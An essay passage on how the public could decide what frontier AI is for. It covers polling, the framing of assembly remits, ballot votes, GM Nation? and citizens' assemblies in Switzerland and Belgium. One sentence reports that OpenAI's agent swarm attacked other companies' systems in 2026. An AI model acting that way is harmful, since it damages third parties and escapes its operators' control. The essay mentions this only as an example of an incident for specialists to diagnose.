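The fifth argument is that experts should inform the decision about what AI is for, but the public should make it. The decision involves questions of value, such as which benefits matter, what risks are worth taking for them and who should bear those risks. Experts in machine learning know more than other people about the technology, but this gives them no special authority on what people should want.

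The political scientist Robert Dahl made this case about an earlier technology in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He called rule by a qualified minority "guardianship", and argued that decisions about nuclear strategy require moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that there is no reason to think strategists have better moral judgement than other people. Oppenheimer's scientific panel had admitted in 1945 that it had no special competence in the political problems the bomb raised.

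Facts and values are hard to separate in practice. Someone might accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in return for a cure for cancer but refuse a one-in-ten chance, so their decision depends on an estimate that only specialists can attempt. The public can still decide how much risk it would accept and for what, while specialists estimate whether a project is within that limit. When specialists disagree, as they do about AI, the public also has to decide how to act under uncertainty, because technical expertise doesn't settle either question.

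The objection that public participation is too slow is harder to answer. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can need to pass a law. Citizens' assemblies also take months to organise.

The purposes of AI development change much less often than the models do, so the public has more time to consider them. Slowness would be a decisive objection if the public had to approve each model. But whether people want machines that can replace them at work will still be a good question after the next three releases, and a public body could answer it before anyone builds such machines. Developers who say there is no time to ask the public also helped create that lack of time, since the pace of development is partly a choice. Amodei himself now wants companies to slow down.

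### Amodei on both sides

No company leader has said more in favour of public control than Amodei, who has also given some of the clearest reasons for postponing it. In November 2025 he told Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025).

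In February 2026 he suggested on a podcast that representative governments might one day contribute to the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's model. But he wouldn't do it yet, "because the legislative process is so slow". By June he wanted government to have the power to block dangerous models, but only over the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also wrote that neither companies nor governments could safely have full control of AI. He told the industry to stop treating public worry as a marketing problem, and called that worry democratic accountability "working as it should".

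In a clip posted by Rupar (2026), Amodei said on 13 September 2026 that it had "always been very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and that government and the public needed a stake. Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked him that month whether he would give the technology up to the government. In the answer Lovely quotes, he feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He preferred "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, which would be "the work of years", though he wouldn't call it handing the technology over. In late November, replying to an Axios article about whether people should surrender some decisions to AI, he said his essays had constantly stressed the need for "legitimate democratic processes".

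These statements are more consistent than Lovely acknowledges. Amodei wants elected governments to be able to stop dangerous models, and he doesn't want any one institution to control AI. Both positions are reasonable, but he hasn't offered a way for the public to decide whether companies should build powerful AI or what it should be for. Lovely is also right about the timing. Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, so joint governance that takes years to set up may come too late to affect that decision.

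### What the polls found

Recent polling shows that Americans are worried about AI and want the government to restrain it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey of US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. AP-NORC conducted the survey in September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*) and published the results on 8 October.

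The ranking of those priorities weakens the argument that the public wants a race with China. Trump's executive order, which puts American dominance first, ranks them nearly in reverse.

On 30 September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development". Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

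A Wall Street Journal poll, which Austin cited in October, found that 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place.

According to the University of Edinburgh, a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found that 60% of UK adults did not feel they had meaningful input on government decisions about AI. A report from the university recommends a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. That recommendation came from a day-long event whose 99 participants included officials, financiers and academics as well as members of the public, so it isn't evidence of what most people want.

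When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But more than half of each group wanted more say over how AI is used in their own lives.

### What polls cannot show

The gap between 64% and 27% is too large to be sampling error, since a random sample of 1,000 people usually comes within about three percentage points of the whole population. It is less clear what people meant by their answers.

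The Wall Street Journal's pause question, as Austin summarises it, covers both AI development and data centres, so a respondent who only wants to stop a noisy data centre near home could say yes. The question also mentions safeguards, which makes a pause sound sensible. At least 6% of respondents must have favoured a pause but not immediate federal regulation, although it is hard to see who other than the federal government would enforce a pause.

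Quinnipiac's question was better because it mentioned a drawback, slower development. But that is hardly a drawback to the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. A harder question would ask whether people would accept later medical treatments or a Chinese lead in AI in return for the safety standards. Such tradeoffs can matter a lot. In 1967, Americans objected more to the Apollo program's cost of $4 billion a year than to the moon landing itself.

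People also answer questions about things they have never considered. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion. AI is real and familiar, but "superintelligence" may mean little to someone who first hears the word in a telephone interview, especially now that American officials use it for ordinary chatbots.

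The polls from the autumn of 2026 mostly concern the pace and safety of AI development, and a person who thinks AI is moving too fast hasn't said what it should be for. The polls are good evidence that the public disagrees with the White House about priorities, and that an elected government takes a political risk if it ignores AI. They don't amount to a public decision about purpose, because nobody gave respondents purposes to choose between, evidence to weigh or responsibility for the outcome.

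### What would count as public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its many signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

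The Statement's two conditions are separate. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could still refuse it, for instance because people didn't want machines to do all the important work. This makes the Statement one of the few prominent documents to treat the purpose of AI as a public decision. At present, companies may build superintelligence unless someone stops them. The Statement would require public approval first, so companies could no longer treat public silence as permission.

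The Statement is only a few lines long and doesn't define buy-in. In a poll of 2,000 US adults that the institute published alongside it, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported the current fast and largely unregulated development. The 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence under some conditions, and so could eventually buy in, with people who never would.

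A majority in a few polls would be a poor test of public approval. Opinion can change within months, and a company with enough money could advertise until it got the results it wanted. A strict polling test would also have stopped Apollo, which Congress funded openly for years while most polls found that the public didn't think it was worth the cost. A recorded vote in an elected legislature is more durable and shows citizens whom to hold responsible. But Apollo mainly put its astronauts at risk. Even if a narrow party-line vote is enough to approve a Moon landing, it would hardly be "strong" approval for a technology that could kill people everywhere.

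A credible test of public agreement would therefore need, at least, a definite proposal that states the system's purpose and specialists' assessment of its danger, approval from people who have had time to examine that proposal, and a vote by a body answerable to voters. It would also have to include people outside the country building the system, since an American vote can't establish that Indians or Brazilians agree. Someone would then have to declare that the public had agreed. The Statement doesn't specify who, but a company waiting to start work would be the wrong choice.

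## Choosing the question and the form of participation

The convenor of a participatory process is the body that commissions it and receives the result. It usually also writes the remit, which is the question participants are given and the limits on what they may recommend. The convenor therefore decides what the public can change before the participants are chosen. For example, NASA asked its public forums how to capture an asteroid but not why it should be captured, so participants could influence only the method.

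### Four tasks for lay people

A convenor can ask lay people to state what their society values and how much risk it will accept. Lay people are well suited to this task because it depends more on values than on technical knowledge, and the work can safely take months. The difficulty is getting an answer that regulators can use, since "as safe as possible" is too vague. Participants could instead compare AI with risks they already accept, such as flying or living near a chemical plant, and say whether superintelligence should have to be safer than those.

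Specialists should diagnose technical incidents. When a swarm of AI agents attacks other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did in 2026, they have to work out very quickly what the agents did and why. A lay group takes months to assemble and can't interpret the computer records. Showing its members the details could also help someone repeat the attack.

Choosing an emergency response is a mixed case. Officials can't wait for an assembly while an attack spreads, but they may go too far if their powers have no limits. Lay people can set those limits in advance, for instance by deciding that a regulator may shut down a data centre for three days without a court order but may not cut off AI services that hospitals depend on.

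Lay people can also review whether a company or a regulator acted properly. Trial jurors do similar work when they hear evidence about events they didn't see and judge a person's conduct against a standard. An assembly reviewing an AI incident would need independent investigators to establish the facts, so that it doesn't have to rely on the company's account. It would also need a standard, which could come from an earlier assembly's statement of values.

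### Asking how and never asking whether

Choosing a purpose for frontier AI is a matter of stating values, but people are rarely asked what that purpose should be. As Lovely complains, companies ask them only how to adjust the technology.

A company can honestly ask the public how its AI should behave. If it asks how its chatbot should discuss abortion, for example, it can act on the answer. It can't decide alone whether the world gets superintelligence, because its rivals could carry on, so a legislature or a group of governments is better placed to ask that question. But a company could still ask whether it should continue its own work, and promise to stop if the answer is no. It misuses participation if it presents thousands of opinions about how a chatbot should behave as support for building the chatbot's successors.

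Governments also narrow the questions they put to the public. In 2019 the French government asked 150 citizens how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Fixing the target in advance was defensible because elected governments had already adopted it. No elected body has adopted a comparable goal for frontier AI, so asking only how to build superintelligence would take the decision to build it for granted.

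### Three remits on superintelligence

Suppose a parliament wants a citizens' assembly on superintelligence. It could write the remit in at least three ways:

- **Whether:** "Should anyone build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks? You may answer yes, no, or not until certain conditions are met."
- **For what:** "If someone builds superintelligence, what should it be for, and what should nobody use it for?"
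- **Under what conditions:** "What must a company prove, and to whom, before it may build superintelligence?"

Only the remit that asks whether to develop frontier AI lets members refuse. But if they simply answered yes, developers would have permission to proceed without members having decided what the AI should be for.

Asking participants only what frontier AI should be for could produce a defined end state and a list of prohibitions, both of which the companies' mission statements lack. But it would prevent participants from rejecting the technology altogether. Those who oppose it would have to help plan it or leave, and the convenor could later describe everyone who stayed as a supporter.

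Under the conditions remit, members could demand outside safety tests, a share of the profits for the public or a vote in parliament. They could also set conditions that no company can meet, which would amount to a ban. But they could not say that they don't want superintelligence even if it is safe.

Small changes in a question's wording can change how people answer. In an American experiment published in 1941, the opinion researcher Donald Rugg asked one group whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 46% said it should. He asked a similar group whether the country should allow such speeches, and 62% said it should not. A question about banning superintelligence might get less support than a question about refusing to allow it, even though both would mean the same rule for companies. Days of discussion probably weaken this effect, but poll respondents and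 many voters answer without them.

A missing option can do more damage. Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power offered three proposals for eventually closing the reactors and no option to keep nuclear power permanently. The two slower proposals won a combined 58%, and the Swedish parliament set 2010 as the end date, but Sweden still runs six reactors. If the parliament in the example struck out "not until certain conditions are met", people who would accept a safe system would have to pick yes or no, and nobody could tell them apart from the enthusiasts or the outright opponents. If it struck out "no", every remaining answer would give some form of permission.

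The definition also matters, because two assemblies could both vote to ban "superintelligence" and mean very different things. On 4 November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence in the city. The ordinance is about technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" and improving itself, according to *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (Sandweiss, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill proposed by Sanders and Casar, has a much lower threshold. It would ban systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That arguably includes some models already on sale.

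People may stray from the subject even when it is narrowly defined. The sponsor of Bloomington's ordinance, Dave Rollo, said on 18 November that it was "emphatically not" about the AI that local businesses and Indiana University use, as reported in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026). Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it the next day, and one of her reasons was that AI already helps research, medicine and education. She also raised stronger objections, asking whether a city has the legal authority to regulate this technology and how it could enforce a ban without monitoring private digital activity. Six of the nine council members could override her at their meeting on 2 December.

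The parliament would do best to ask first whether to build frontier AI, with all three answers available, and then ask every member what purposes and conditions should apply if it is built. Members who voted no should help write these too, because they may lose the vote and are the most likely to notice a weak safeguard. The remit should also let members object to the question itself. All this takes longer than answering one question, so a convenor with only a weekend should ask just whether to build.

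### Comparing the forms

Marchant and Askland (2003), in *GM Foods*, looked at how the public could take part in decisions about genetically modified (GM) crops, and found that most methods had one of two faults. Either only a few people took part, usually from interest groups, or large numbers took part and nothing ensured that they were informed. The main forms deal with this problem in different ways. Sizes and costs vary a lot, but a national process would usually fall somewhere near these ranges:

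| Form | Who takes part | Typical size | Time and cost | What it produces | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | Anyone who chooses to reply | Dozens to many thousands | One to three months; mostly staff time | Arguments and objections | Organised interests dominate |
| Opinion poll | A sample of the population | 1,000 to 2,000 | Days or weeks; tens of thousands of dollars | Percentages for fixed answers | People answer without having thought about it |
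| Deliberative poll | A random sample | 200 to 500 | A weekend, plus months of preparation; hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | Opinions before and after discussion | Organisers write all the options |
| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lottery | 50 to 150 | Several weekends over some months; hundreds of thousands to several million dollars | Recommendations with reasons | The convenor shelves them |
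| Referendum or ballot initiative | Every voter who turns out | Thousands to millions | Often a year or more; millions of dollars for a big campaign | A yes or no, often binding | A crude question and one-sided spending |
| Lay seats on a board | A few appointed members | One to five | Years; fees and expenses | A voice in many small decisions | Experts outnumber them |

Officials can use a written consultation to find problems they have missed, but they shouldn't count the replies as votes. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments about its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Moving a consultation online doesn't give it more influence. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between informing, consulting, involving and co-creating,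 and finds that most digital tools for citizens still use the less accountable of these modes.

Ordinary polls represent people who would never write to a regulator, but on AI regulation they offer "only broad indicators" of how the public may judge different proposals, according to *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026). A deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample before and after its members deliberate, is a better measure of considered opinion. In eight deliberative polls that Texas electricity companies held between 1996 and 1998, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% on average, and the companies later invested in wind power. But participants in a deliberative poll still answer the organisers' questions, so the results would probably leave out any purpose for AI that the organisers hadn't thought of.

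Members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations, which makes this form better for open questions. Such assemblies are no longer unusual. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites an international count of 733 assemblies, juries and similar lottery-based processes between 1986 and October 2023. But the members end up knowing far more about the issue than the rest of the public, who may see no reason to trust a hundred strangers.

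Reserving committee seats for lay people suits ongoing work. American rules require the boards that approve research on human subjects to include at least one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution. The same person can meet both requirements, and a board needs at least five members, so a single outsider may sit with four insiders. Lay members of an AI company's safety committee could notice when managers ignore a problem. They would be poorly suited to deciding what the whole industry is for, because nobody chose them to represent the public and they would see only one company.

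### Votes on AI so far

The public has voted on nuclear energy at least three times, contrary to the claim in *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) that very few votes, if any, have dealt with powerful technologies such as nuclear energy. Besides the Swedish vote, there was one in California in 1976, when voters rejected new limits on nuclear plants. Austrians voted in 1978 on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. 50.5% said no and it never opened, which shows that voters can stop a technology even after others have paid for it.

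California has come closest to a vote on frontier AI with an initiative that Alexander Oldham filed in December 2025. It would have created an appointed seven-member commission that could limit the expansion of an AI system's capabilities if the company's safety plan was inadequate. Oldham needed 546,651 signatures in 180 days, but he withdrew the initiative on 26 February 2026, about three weeks after he could start collecting them, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. If it had passed, voters would have left the hard decisions to the commission without giving it a purpose to apply.

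Oldham didn't get to write the official title and summary that people would see first, because in California the attorney general prepares them (California Secretary of State, *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation*, 2026). The title was "Regulates certain large artificial intelligence (AI) companies". Loss of human control, which might have alarmed people into signing, appeared only in the summary, as did a cost of tens of millions of dollars a year, most of which would have fallen on the companies. Having an official write the text prevents the worst slanting by campaigners, but the official's choices also affect the result.

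Most ballot initiatives fail. Klaus and colleagues count 2,152 in California since 1911, of which 19% reached the ballot and voters passed 35% of those, or about one in fifteen overall. Voters who are unsure tend to vote no and keep things as they are, so the result can depend on whether they are asked to ban superintelligence or to permit it. Their no votes would count against a ban, but if companies needed voters' permission to build superintelligence, the same votes would count against building it.

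Companies can write ballot questions too. In late 2025 OpenAI proposed a California initiative on children's use of chatbots that competed with one from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while the rival version had new bans on what AI systems children could use. They merged their proposals in January 2026. Common Sense had wanted to let private individuals sue, but the merged version left enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Common Sense's founder, James Steyer, said the merger would avoid confusing voters with competing measures. The merger also meant that two organisations privately settled a choice that voters might have made.

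On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Port Washington, Wisconsin, had already voted 66% to 34% to require voter approval for future special tax districts of $10 million or more, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

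These votes had force because towns control their own land, though a company that loses can build in another town. They are much weaker evidence of what voters think AI should be for. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among the voters' concerns, along with the rapid growth of AI infrastructure. A voter who wants AI to cure cancer could oppose a data centre next door, and one who fears superintelligence could support it for the jobs.

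### How the form changed the answer in GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003 Britain held a public debate called GM Nation? on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Open meetings, specially selected groups and a national survey all covered the subject within a few months, so their results can be compared.

According to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, who evaluated the debate, the government sponsored it at arm's length and promised to take the findings into account. A steering board of GM supporters, opponents and agnostics oversaw the work, the New Statesman (2003) reported. The organisers had to fight to get a budget of £500,000. Michael Meacher, an environment minister until 2003, later told The Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate".

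The open part began with six regional events, followed by somewhere between 400 and 700 local meetings. Anyone could attend, or fill in a feedback form on paper or online, and 36,557 people completed one. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) reproduces the official analysis:

- 54% never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom.
- 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of contaminating other crops.
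- 13% wanted more research first.
- 2% would accept them in any circumstances.
- 8% were happy to eat GM food, and 86% were not.

These results probably reflect who chose to reply. People with strong views are more willing to spend an evening at a meeting or request a form, and the steering board's chairman, Malcolm Grant, conceded early on that open meetings would not attract average members of the public. Slanted wording doesn't explain the results, since six of the 13 statements that people could agree or disagree with were critical of GM and seven were favourable. The organisers also looked for signs of a coordinated campaign and found almost none.

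To check for this, the organisers recruited ten "narrow-but-deep" groups, leaving out anyone with much knowledge of or involvement in the controversy. Each group met twice, about two weeks apart, and its members explored the subject in between. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that they had no fixed position at first and expressed more doubt than the open participants. They didn't want GM crops grown soon either, but they favoured delay, whereas just over half of the open participants wanted a permanent ban. They were also more willing to see benefits, such as cheaper medicines.

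After two weeks of learning about the technology, participants were more convinced of its medical benefits, but also more worried about its risks and almost completely uncertain about its long-term effects on health. This gives reason to doubt the expectation, held by some scientists, that the public will support a technology once it understands it, and also the expectation that an assembly on AI would calm people down.

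The evaluators then commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI. It found 36% against GM food, 13% in favour and about two in five neither for nor against, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The official analysis put only 12% of the feedback forms in a group with no fixed position. The questions differed, so the gap between 54% and 36% doesn't exactly measure the effect of the form of participation. But the evaluators had good reason to conclude that outright opposition was probably lower in the population than in the open debate.

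Both sides used the findings selectively. Friends of the Earth told ministers that the public had rejected GM crops. CropGen, a lobby group funded by the biotechnology industry, complained that campaigners had organised and chaired many of the meetings. The official report claimed that the selected groups showed the open participants were not so different from everyone else. The selected groups did share the open participants' unease, but they wanted to wait, while the open participants wanted a ban. Ten small groups can't supply national percentages, but they did show that a minister's choice of whom to ask would change the advice he got. In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize for growing, with conditions, and its maker withdrew it within weeks.

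Few other cases allow a comparison like this. Rowe et al. (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework*, point out that organisers rarely evaluate public engagement, and that when they do, the evidence is generally poor.

### Matching the question to the form

A convenor can start from what it needs to know:

- **What is wrong with this draft rule on AI?** A written consultation, read for its arguments.
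- **How worried are people, and about what?** An opinion poll, repeated with the same wording.
- **Which of these four proposals would people prefer if they knew more?** A deliberative poll.
- **What should superintelligence be for, and how much risk is acceptable?** A citizens' assembly, since members may want something that nobody has proposed.
- **What may officials do in an AI emergency?** A citizens' assembly, well before the emergency.
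- **Did a company or regulator act properly?** A smaller lottery-chosen jury, with independent investigators.
- **Is a company keeping its promises from month to month?** Lay seats on a board that also has expert staff.
- **What caused this incident?** Specialists, who should publish as much as they safely can.

Deciding whether to build superintelligence at all needs two forms of participation, first an assembly and then a vote. An assembly can work out a proposal with a clear definition and more than two options, which voters in a referendum can't do. A legislature or the voters can then accept or reject the proposal, which gives everyone outside the assembly a say. If the vote came first, the winners would still have to agree on what they had voted for. This happened in Britain after the 2016 referendum, when 52% voted to leave the European Union without choosing among very different ways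 of leaving, and Parliament argued about them for more than three years.

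## Running a citizens' assembly on AI

Organisers in several countries have brought together citizens chosen by lottery to discuss AI. They don't always call these groups assemblies. DemocracyNext lists juries, panels and councils among the other names.

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held the best-documented assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it day by day. Belgium's foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs) ran a panel in early 2024, while Belgium was chairing the meetings of EU ministers. The ministry itself chose AI as the theme, and the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) gives the panel's conclusions. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data organised a small People's Panel on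 AI around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. South Korea's government began the most recent process in September 2026, according to Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026).

| Assembly | Convenor | Members | Time | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | A university's AI centre | 40 | Four days over two weekends | Which issues does AI raise, and what should society and politicians do about them? |
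| Belgium, 2024 | Foreign ministry | 60 | Three weekends | How should AI develop in Europe, what are its risks and opportunities, and what should Europe focus on for five years? |
| Britain, 2023 | Campaign group | 11 | About a week | What should government, industry and others do about AI? |
| South Korea, 2026 | Presidential committee | 200 | Ten days of study at home, then two days together | What should a "basic society" look like in the AI era? |

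### Invitations

Organisers first have to choose a list of people to invite, and anyone missing from it cannot take part. Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 or over. The Belgian organisers drew 16,200 names from a commercial database covering three million residents, about a quarter of the population. The Koreans dialled random telephone numbers, which requires no list of names but misses people who ignore unknown callers.

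Most people who receive an invitation turn it down or never reply. In Switzerland, 734 people filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them, or 2.5% of the people invited, were willing and able to attend all four days. In Belgium, 1,170 people volunteered, or 7.2% of those invited, more than the organisers had expected. The organisers knew poorer people volunteer less often, so they sent half the letters to people in less favourable circumstances.

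The subject can also put people off. The EPFL AI Center thinks the technical topic may have discouraged people who didn't feel familiar with AI from answering. A letter that described the subject as the country's future and explained the details later would probably attract fewer enthusiasts.

### The lottery

A simple random draw can easily miss small groups. Suppose 5% of a population speaks a minority language at home. Each person drawn has a 95% chance of not speaking it at home, so the chance that a draw of *n* people includes no speaker is 0.95 to the power *n*. That is about 13% for 40 people and about 0.6% for 100. A country has many groups of this size, so a draw of 40 will probably miss at least one.

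Organisers therefore set quotas, or targets for how many members should have a certain trait. The Swiss organisers set theirs for age, sex, education and political views, then weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group close to all the targets at once. People with university degrees made up 44% of survey respondents, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. The draw worked less well for the political right, which made up 11% of survey respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of members. Jura, one of the smallest cantons, supplied 20% of the members. The EPFL AI Center points out that a few refusals and replacements can have a large effect in a group of 40.

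Some organisers deliberately set quotas that make the group less like the population. The Belgian organisers reserved about a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25, and the Koreans reserved half for people aged 15 to 34, who will live with the effects of AI the longest. This is reasonable for a discussion, but if the members vote, young people will have a larger share of the votes than their share of the population.

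Quotas correct only for the traits that organisers measure. If half of a country fears AI, and 4% of the fearful people volunteer but only 2% of the others, two thirds of the volunteers will be fearful. Quotas for age, sex and education will leave that imbalance in place if fear is equally common across those groups. The Swiss members voted regularly in referendums, and most lived in households with enough money, so they may also have differed in other ways from people who stayed away.

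One remedy is a quota for attitudes to the subject. Britain's 2020 climate assembly had one for concern about climate change. An AI assembly could do the same, but the organisers would need a reliable estimate of what the whole population thinks about AI. A survey that only a tenth of people answer, like the Swiss one, can't provide one.

### Making the lottery fair to volunteers

Quotas also give some volunteers a better chance of a seat than others. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues (2021) worked out how to keep those differences as small as possible.

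The problem arises, for example, when 20 people volunteer for two seats and the quotas require one man and one woman, one under 40 and the other over 40. The volunteers are one younger woman, one older man, nine younger men and nine older women. The younger woman can sit only with the older man, which makes one permitted pair. Any younger man can sit with any older woman, which makes 81 more.

If the organisers pick one of the 82 pairs at random, the younger woman and the older man each have about a 1% chance of being chosen, while everyone else has about 11%. But the organisers could give the pair containing the younger woman and the older man a 10% chance and divide the other 90% equally among the remaining 81 pairs. Then all 20 volunteers have exactly a 10% chance, and the quotas are still met.

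A volunteer's chance of a seat is the sum of the chances that the lottery gives to each permitted group that includes them. The algorithm looks for the lottery that makes the lowest individual chance as high as the quotas allow. It then raises the next lowest as far as possible without reducing the first, and so on. A real pool has far too many permitted groups to list, so the algorithm searches for the useful ones.

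Flanigan and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from ten assemblies. The selection method that many organisers used at the time gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat, and the algorithm raised the lowest chances considerably. Quotas often make it impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance. If they require ten people without a degree and only ten volunteer, all ten are certain to get in. The algorithm also makes the draw fair only among volunteers, so it doesn't correct for people who ignored the invitation.

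### Payment and support

The Belgian members received €320 each for three weekends, or about €53 a day. The organisers also provided meals, professional childcare for children under 12, and hotel rooms for people who lived more than 100 km from Brussels. Members could bring a companion if they needed help, and spoke in their own language throughout. All 60 people came to the first weekend and only three dropped out, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union.

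The organisers paid members €53 a day, which doesn't replace the wages of someone who works at weekends. They paid it only after the whole panel had finished, which encourages people to stay but makes someone short of money wait two months. People with no more than primary education made up 7% of the organisers' target for the panel and 3% of its members. A convenor could pay members for each day they attend, at a rate close to an average wage.

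### Evidence and speakers

Whoever chooses the speakers has a lot of influence over what members think about. The Belgian organisers tried to limit that influence by beginning with the members' own questions. Members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications, in areas such as health, defence and the media, then prepared questions that experts answered the next day. A committee of specialists in AI, deliberation and government oversaw the process. The organisers left out explanations of how AI works because they thought citizens' expertise was "social and human, not technological".

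That was sensible for a discussion of AI at work or in hospitals, but it would be a mistake for one on superintelligence, because members would need to know things such as how companies train a model and why testers can't always predict what it will do.

In Switzerland the main speaker was Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organised and partly funded the assembly. He gave the introduction to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. The other expert named in the report, Olga Baranova, came from CH++, an association Salathé co-founded. Two members of the Swiss parliament, from the Centre party and the Greens, also took part.

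In one proposal, the assembly asks for lasting public funding for AI research, giving EPFL as an example of a possible recipient and mentioning Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build. This doesn't prove that the speakers swayed anyone. Before the assembly, 57% of survey respondents already trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members also gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but they could only judge the arguments they heard, so a high score doesn't show that they heard every important one. A university that might benefit from the recommendations should let someone else choose the speakers.

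Assemblies also need their facts checked. The Belgian report repeats a claim that a video viewed 14 billion times uses as much energy as all the households of Ghent in a year. The only video with that many views at the time was a children's song just over two minutes long. Based on the International Energy Agency's estimate for streaming, the true figure is probably about a tenth of that, and streaming a video isn't AI. An independent fact-checker could have corrected the claim before the members used it to argue for eco-labels.

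Members of both assemblies came to think better of AI. The Belgians' average trust in it rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their belief that it threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. In GM Nation?, by contrast, people who spent two weeks learning about GM crops became more worried about the risks. The Belgian change may be partly due to fifteen demonstrations of useful applications and to other events during those two months. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used a better design for its October 2025 deliberative poll, comparing 202 participants across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups.

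### Small groups

Members do most of their talking in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps the discussion going and makes sure everyone can speak. The Swiss members began by agreeing on their own rules for listening, speaking time and confidentiality. They also did a power walk, an exercise meant to make them aware that some people find it easier to speak up than others.

Good facilitation doesn't always work. One Belgian member agreed with the content of a message on human control of AI but abstained from the vote on it because he felt he had barely been able to take part in the debate.

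Organisers also have to decide whether each group should specialise. On the third day the Swiss assembly split into five groups with one issue each, so about eight people set the objectives for each issue. This allowed more detail, but a couple of forceful members could shape what the other 32 later saw. The Belgians rotated people among the groups, which exposes each idea to more of the panel but leaves less time for details.

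### Drafting

The Swiss members grouped their concerns into eight clusters, narrowed these to five issues by merging and selecting, wrote two objectives for each issue, and drafted proposals for society and for politicians. On the last day, an editor changed the text on a large screen while everyone watched.

This makes it hard for organisers to slip in their own words, but text that 40 people write in a day can be vague. A proposal to "develop and adopt protective measures" for workers gives a minister nothing specific to do. The proposal to tax AI providers that cause lasting job losses is much clearer, although it doesn't specify how anyone would prove that a provider caused the losses. Members could improve such proposals by asking a lawyer to point out the gaps overnight and then deciding themselves how to fill them.

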